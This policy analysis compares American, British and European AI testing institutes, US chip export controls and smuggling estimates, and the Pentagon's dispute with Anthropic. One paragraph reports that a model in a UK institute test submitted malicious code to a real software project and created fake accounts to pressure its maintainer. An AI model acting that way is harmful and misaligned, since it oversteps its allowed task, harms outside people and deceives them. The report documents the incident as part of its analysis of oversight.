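Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a new focus on the potential of commercial AI, alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quoted Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) did not include AI escaping human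 control among CAISI's five focus areas, which were the adoption of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

CAISI continued testing and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that these allowed testing in classified environments. Commerce had also updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Five large developers had therefore agreed to let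 the government examine their models before release without any law requiring it, a better result than sceptics of voluntary testing would have predicted.

CAISI was short of money and leadership. A letter from members of Congress, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), says CAISI got $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion appropriation, or about half a percent. The budget request described in NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) would, if funded, raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, while shrinking NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole.

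CAISI had a worse problem with its leadership. It gained and lost a director within days in April 2026, according to an Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

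### Voluntary tests and secret rules

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on testing frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build classified benchmarks to measure how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer that volunteers gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

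The order expressly forbids using it to create a licensing requirement or any other compulsory approval. It would give government testers no power to delay the release, even if they found something alarming on the twenty-ninth day.

The order also left CAISI with a small part in work it was already doing. It does not name CAISI. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, and several other bodies about the scheme as a whole, but the NSA does not have to consult Commerce about which models are covered. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that some officials thought the order gave CAISI's work to a new group. The *Journal* described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Cairncross was also one of the officials who had told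 CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

The halt to publication drew a complaint from the president's own party. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about the reported instruction (Senator Budd's office, 2026). A single rational government would have had little reason to stop its testing centre from publishing while setting up a second testing scheme. Allison's bargaining model explains the episode more easily, since several officials wanted control of frontier AI and, for much of the year, CAISI had no permanent director to argue for it.

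There is a decent case for moving some tests into classified agencies. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass, and an attacker might learn something from a detailed hacking benchmark. The NSA also knows far more about breaking into computers than a measurement laboratory does.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. But they already work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the AI industry than of the agency they were checking.

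The Congressional Research Service raised more basic problems. The order did not define a covered model or provide new money, and it left unclear who would do the technical work. Developers could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Putting sensitive details about many models into federal systems would also give spies an attractive target.

The White House met its deadline of 1 August. A White House official announced that the tests were ready but did not immediately explain how the government would measure or report the results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework was unclassified, but the White House withheld it anyway, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. This is much harder to defend than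 keeping the test questions secret, because nobody could cheat on a hacking test by reading the rules about who sees a model and when. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

More than ten companies discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the tests would for now cover only closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be left out. This gap is odd because a developer can withdraw a closed model that proves dangerous but can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied. It was unclear after the meeting whether the framework was final. Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick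 were leading the work jointly, with no single official in charge.

It is also doubtful that the scheme is voluntary in practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by 高, said companies cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Events in June support this view. Days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. By the end of the month OpenAI had, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, noted that the order was deliberately voluntary, yet one company faced what amounted to a licence requirement. American officials had shown that they could stop a model, but they did it through export controls, not through the institute that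 tested models.

The security agencies' interest kept growing. In August, Defense One (2026) described months of internal debate over the NSA's role in AI. An NSA official said the agency was having many conversations with frontier companies, but would not say whether any had given it an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers, or testing the security of classified networks. A plan that assumes the government "has access" to frontier models needs to specify which kind.

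On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in three years. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main government contact for testing.

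Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others expected that being closer to the president would bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The British institute also began close to the head of government, so being close to power does not by itself ruin a testing body. The ban on publishing is a stronger reason for concern, because outsiders can no longer tell whether anyone has altered the findings.

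### What an American agency can do without Chevron

CAISI makes no rules, so it faces few legal challenges. An agency that regulated AI would face a difficulty that most 2023 licensing proposals did not have to address.

Agencies get their powers from statutes, and statutes are often vague. For forty years American courts followed a doctrine called Chevron deference, after a 1984 Supreme Court case. If a statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable, the court had to accept that reading, even if the judge would have chosen another. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means.

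The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024), written before the ruling, illustrates the difference with a case about electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". When the department applied its standards to motors of up to 3 horsepower, manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. They lost because the court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would decide which reading was best, and the manufacturers would have a better chance.

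AI raises many problems of statutory interpretation. Suppose Congress created a licensing agency for "frontier models" and defined them by the computing power used in the main training run. Reasoning models might fall below the threshold, the problem Ball found with existing thresholds. Under Chevron, the agency could have read an ambiguous definition to include them and expected a court to accept that reading if it was reasonable. Now that Chevron has been overruled, companies have more reason to sue.

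The same is true when an agency applies an old law to a new technology. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", wording that dates from 1938, and judges will decide how much of AI it covers. They must consider an agency's view respectfully, but they have to follow it only if it persuades them.

Congress can avoid much of the problem through careful drafting. The Institute for Law & AI points out that conservative and liberal jurists agree that a statute can expressly give an agency discretion, for example by authorising the Commerce Department to define "frontier model" as it sees fit. A court would then decide only whether the department had stayed within that discretion. But Congress would have to pass such a law first, and every later administration would inherit the discretion, including any that wanted to define the term so narrowly that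 it covered nothing. A separate rule, the major questions doctrine, requires clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance, which would very likely include banning the release of a leading AI model.

An executive order can only direct agencies to use powers they already have. This is one reason both presidents' testing schemes depended heavily on the companies' cooperation.

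### London: expertise without legal powers

The British institute began as a taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chose in June 2023. Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament passed no law to create it, and it cannot require developers to provide a model or stop them from releasing one.

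The British institute began with a government commitment of £100 million over two years, according to Chatham House, which notes that the major laboratories spend more than that in a week. The American institute got far less. The Associated Press put its $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

The institute spent much of its money on hiring people who could have worked at the companies, including some who previously had. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which other researchers adopted. The institute's testing gave the companies something in return for access, because a good outside test can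 find a flaw that the developer missed.

At Bletchley Park, the leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but months later most had not done so. By late 2024, the British and American institutes were jointly testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and publishing the results. The companies took part voluntarily and can still refuse.

Labour took office in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, so the institute had more reason to expect a larger role than abolition. The bill did not appear. Instead, in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, dropped bias and free speech from its remit, and gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI. By late 2026 the government, now under Andy Burnham, was putting an international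 agreement, the Manchester Compact, ahead of a British AI law.

Whittlestone explains in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* why a government with other priorities might keep such an institute. Monitoring what AI can do helps ministers who care about growth spot useful technology, and helps those who care about national security prepare for attacks. Whittlestone insists that these benefits be genuine and not a cover for a safety agenda. In Britain they seem to have been genuine enough, since the institute's new name made the security purpose explicit and it kept researching how to keep advanced AI under human control.

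It also kept publishing. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed all the steps. Because the result was public, an official or a hospital could act on it. The American centre was told to stop publishing at about the time of the June order.

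In July 2026 one of the institute's own tests went wrong. Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, and in October it published an investigation. The episode shows that government testing carries its own risks, and plans for a testing agency seldom account for them. A weaker or more political body might not have disclosed the incident.

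The institute still can't do anything about a bad result except tell people. If it found that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and the developer released the model anyway, British ministers would have to find some other legal power or ask the US government for help.

### Brussels: legal powers on a slow timetable

The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force that August, regulates uses of AI such as hiring and policing, but it also has a chapter on general-purpose models, which the AI Office is responsible for enforcing. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model has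 to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The companies had begun lobbying well before that. Chatham House notes that France and Germany also successfully pressed for weaker requirements on these models, because they were concerned about competitiveness. It reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million.

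A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and civil society. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should state in advance which risks they would not accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

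Chatham House calls the code "highly contested and non-binding" and therefore vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. That is true of the code, but the act behind it is binding. Meta, which did not sign the code, must still show by other means that it complies with the act.

For the first year, the AI Office could do little to a developer that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

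In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk uses as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology laws. It did so partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and partly because of pressure from industry and Washington. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on new dates.

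| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus deal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to investigate and fine their developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
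| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay therefore affected the parts of the act that matter least to plans for controlling advanced AI. The rules for the most capable models kept their timetable, and the Commission's proposal would have expanded the AI Office's role to include supervising many of the products that developers build on their own models.

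It is harder to predict whether the Office will use its powers. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle industrial policy and the rest of the act. Chatham House says the act allocated €1 billion for enforcement and implementation, which covers much more than supervising a few frontier developers.

The Commission's record with other technology laws suggests that its enforcement will be slow. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023, and fined the company two years later. At that pace, a case opened on the first day of the AI Office's new powers would end in August 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 25% to 50% chance that AGI will have arrived by then.

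### Which design has lasted

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | November 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Basis | Decision by a department | Decision by a department | Commission decision, then statute |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand access |
| Power over a release | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
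| Money | About $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | "Tiny", according to ABC News | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Recent work | Tests with unpublished results | Published tests and an incident investigation | Supervising developers under the AI Act |

The executive order proved the least durable instrument. President Biden created the 2023 reporting duties by executive order, and President Trump ended them by rescinding it. A later president could rescind the 2026 order just as easily, and one who opposes it may take office in January 2029.

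Legal duties have lasted best when set by statute. A strong push to loosen European technology law left the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models largely unchanged. To change the act, the Commission has to propose an amendment, and both the Parliament and a large majority of member states have to accept it. Any of these steps can stop a measure, so repealing the act would be slow, as passing it was. But a law can stay in force while the authority responsible for it does very little, and the AI Office has not had its powers long enough for anyone to rule that out.

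Usefulness to the security services gave British ministers a reason to keep funding their institute, but in Washington it attracted larger agencies, which took over part of CAISI's work. The difference may be that the British institute had already gathered much of its government's expertise on frontier models, so other departments needed it. CAISI had a small staff, and its rivals included the NSA. If that is right, an institute that relies on being useful to the security services has to grow quickly, before they decide to do the work themselves.

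Three cases are too few to settle this. The British one was an easy test because Labour wanted more AI regulation than the Conservatives did, whereas Trump came to office promising less. Nobody knows how the British institute would fare under a prime minister who regarded AI safety as a pretext for censorship.

Security backing also changes what gets tested. The benchmarks in Trump's order measure only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its developers or designing pathogens could fall outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety towards protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks. A plan that relies on the NSA to notice a loss of control therefore depends on tests that the order does not require.

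CAISI is still good value. It has done more than 40 evaluations on a budget of about $10 million a year, and without them the companies would have been the main judges of their own models. Its worst problems in 2026 were the ban on publishing and the rapid turnover of directors. A short statute could deal with both by requiring the centre to publish its unclassified findings and giving its director a fixed term. That would demand much less of the government than a licensing system, but the president whose officials stopped the publishing would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override a veto.

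## Controls on exporting AI chips

A government can restrict the chips used to train advanced AI models without being able to test the models themselves. The United States has limited sales of those chips to China since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence, from two presidencies, on how the strategy works. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, never had enough staff to enforce the rules well. The Trump administration also changed the rules' purpose, which a larger staff would not have prevented.

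### Why planners like chips

Frontier models need very large numbers of chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number for GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites estimates that a single model could need millions by 2030. Clusters of that size use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The chips also come from few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest circuits.

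Safety strategists hope that denying chips to a rival will give the leading developers time to be careful, and a reliable count of chips might one day help to verify a treaty. But the US government's stated aim in 2022 was to keep advanced computing away from China's military. Safety planners were therefore relying on officials who had a different goal and could stop restricting chips without feeling that they had abandoned AI safety.

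The strategy also requires a government to know where chips go after they leave the factory. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a 2023 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warned that smuggling was still limited but could grow. It called for a registry of chips, a bigger budget for BIS, and checks on buyers in South-East Asia. The checks are especially difficult because American agents have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore.

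### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules covered all chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it slowed just enough to stay legal. The Commerce Department restricted those chips too a year later, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. Until then, the government's aim had stayed the same, and it had revised its rules in response to Nvidia's new chips.

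In President Biden's last full week in office, Commerce issued the "diffusion rule", which extended the controls to most of the world. It left close allies almost unrestricted and capped the number of advanced chips that most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, could buy. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Commerce called the rule too bureaucratic and said it treated friendly countries as second-class. BIS would have struggled to police caps in more than a hundred countries, but the repeal removed a limit on the supply of chips to the places where smugglers bought them.

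The administration restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then agreed in July to let them resume. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips in China, although the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The government would take 25%, according to the legal-news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip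 sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips travelled to China through the United States so the government could collect its share as a tariff.

| Nvidia chip | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|
| A100, H100, H200 | Barred under the 2022 rules; case by case since January 2026 |
| A800, H800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Legal until April 2025; sales allowed again from July 2025 |
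| Blackwell (such as the B200) | Barred |

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its announcement that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A reasonable argument for this is that if Chinese developers depend on Nvidia's chips and software, Nvidia's Chinese competitor Huawei earns less and has less to invest. But that argument supports selling many chips, while the original policy aimed to limit sales. The government also takes a share of the revenue, so it earns more when it approves more sales. A safety plan that relies on chips being scarce would fail under this policy even if BIS enforced every licence perfectly.

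In the first half of 2026 Beijing did more than Washington to keep the H200 out of China, though the shipment figures alone might have suggested that Washington was still restricting exports. The United States granted licences in May, but H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received China's first import approvals in August. Even then, most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

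Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips in November. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### A small bureau with a large job

David Peters, the head of export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that his unit had received $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) puts the 2026 figure at $122 million, with 299 positions and 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. Kessler said the unit was "spread too thin" and should be "orders of magnitude larger", but asked for $301 million and 669 positions, a little over twice its 2026 size.

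The shortage was worst in the regions with the most smuggling. Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* found that a single export control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, and that BIS relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008. BIS has also taken on other work, launching more than a dozen investigations to support Trump's tariffs. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) described staff departures, slow licensing and a lack of policy direction at the bureau. Its weakness also hurt companies trying to make lawful sales.

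Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, by Kessler's count. But the three big settlements he named concerned chipmaking equipment, chip-design software, and microelectronics and car software. Large companies can pay such fines, but a shell company set up to smuggle AI chips may have no assets to collect.

Criminal cases matter more for smugglers. In the largest case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. The cases in Texas and Florida were much smaller. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists 1,776 chips in a case against the company Hao Global and 400 in one involving the company Janford Realtor. Some cases depend entirely on other governments. Singapore, for example, charged three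 men over servers worth $390 million.

Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, also asked Congress for higher fines. The maximum is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater. Smuggling may still be profitable despite the risk of such a fine. In one deal on Epoch AI's list, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. If the smuggler had a one-in-four chance of paying twice the original price, the expected fine would be $25 million, less than half of the $53 million mark-up. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom police in the US or friendly countries can arrest.

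### Estimating the smuggled chips

Nobody outside government reliably knows how much AI compute China has, and the US government may not know either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only "hope" that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Sellers described simple methods, such as using foreign shell companies and relabelling shipments as tea or toys.

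Epoch AI used two methods to extend the estimate to the end of 2025. It measured the chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

The diversion estimate starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false reports and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total, but it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

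The resale estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the likely number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave about 700,000 chips. It ran many simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and combined the two results into a median of 660,000 chips, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median represents about a third of China's total AI computing power.

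The agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the itemised diversions. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

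According to customs data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips.

How much this leakage matters depends on the plan's goal. Even the low estimate of 290,000 chips is more than eleven times the number used to train GPT-4. Leakage on that scale would defeat a plan to stop anyone in China from training a powerful model, but a plan to keep Chinese developers behind might still work, since they would presumably have bought far more chips if it had been legal.

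### Whether the controls slowed China

The best evidence that the controls have worked is the gap in computing power between the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

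Chinese developers also kept choosing American chips when they could get them. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public had used Chinese chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

Money may still explain part of the difference across the industry. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what developers can do with it. DeepSeek's R1 impressed American researchers in January 2025, and DeepSeek reported training the model behind it on 2,048 H800s, the slowed chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the first rules.

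Chinese customers can also rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and controls on where chips are located do little to prevent this. Renting them this way is generally legal, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves it out.

The most serious argument against the controls is that they gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could make tens of millions of dies (the silicon at the heart of a chip) a year for Huawei's Ascend line if it devoted all its advanced capacity to that line. James reported in August 2026 that Chinese-made chips already dominated the Chinese market.

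AI chips also need high-speed memory, which China has trouble making. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory. If that is right, the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment have done more to hold China back than the much-debated controls on finished chips. They may also be easier to enforce, because there are fewer suppliers and a lithography machine is much harder to smuggle than a server. But they depend on cooperation from other countries, especially the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

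### Congress tries to fix the purpose

In 2025 Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, an earlier attempt to restrict chip exports, from the annual defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that senators moved to add three measures to the next defence bill in July 2026, even though the 2025 defeat had suggested that further restrictions were politically unlikely.

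The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to be able to report their location, and exporters would have to notify the government if a chip was diverted or tampered with. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment and apply American controls to companies in countries that refused.

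A trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google argued that location tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML. A scandal at Nvidia had more effect than either objection. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, partly over an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but the company soon rehired him. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren said the main questions included "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

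Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, was the last person who could have stopped the measures on his own, and he approved them that week. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that all three were in the House's final text of the defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass.

A statute would make it harder for a president to trade Blackwell chips for a share of the revenue or for concessions at a summit. But the ban is narrow. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Washington still allows H200 sales case by case, and a ban lasting only the minimum 18 months would end in mid-2028, before Trump leaves office.

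Enforcement would still depend on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Congress funds through a separate spending bill. The bureau requested $303 million for 2026, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), but got $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Location reports from chips would give its investigators much better leads, but Kessler told Congress in July that they already had more leads than they could handle.

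## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and plans for a government-run AI project

Some AI safety strategists want the state to go beyond restricting chips or testing models and to own, direct or become a partner in the leading AI project. This works only if the people running the state want roughly the same limits on AI as the strategists do. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is evidence about whether they do, because the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its model Claude and cut the company off when it refused.

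### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AGI by about 2027 and some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading laboratories and cloud providers would more or less agree to join, perhaps on terms like those between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin, rather than simply being seized by officials. He expected the core researchers to move to a secure site.

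Much of his argument was that a start-up had little chance of stopping Chinese spies from stealing its model weights, whereas the government has long experience guarding nuclear secrets. He also wanted superintelligence to be under an elected president and a military chain of command rather than a chief executive. Finally, he argued that a single project would end the race between American companies, so its managers could use some of their lead over China to work on safety.

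In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis described a milder version they called "soft nationalization". In it, AI companies stay private, but the government gradually gains control of them through security rules, contracts, emergency powers and perhaps partial ownership.

Partial government ownership has a precedent in the chip industry. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of Intel in return for $8.9 billion in federal support that the company was already due to receive. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A similar stake in an AI developer would give officials no new power to inspect a model or stop its release, but it would give the government a financial interest in the developer's fast growth. The government's share of Nvidia's sales to China created the same conflict of interest.

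Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, another research group, argued in 2024 against merging the West's AI projects into one. They thought a merger might not slow the race with China, and they worried most that it would concentrate power, since no rival project would be left to check it. How much that concentration matters depends largely on what the government would do with the power.

### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

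American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk.

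That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

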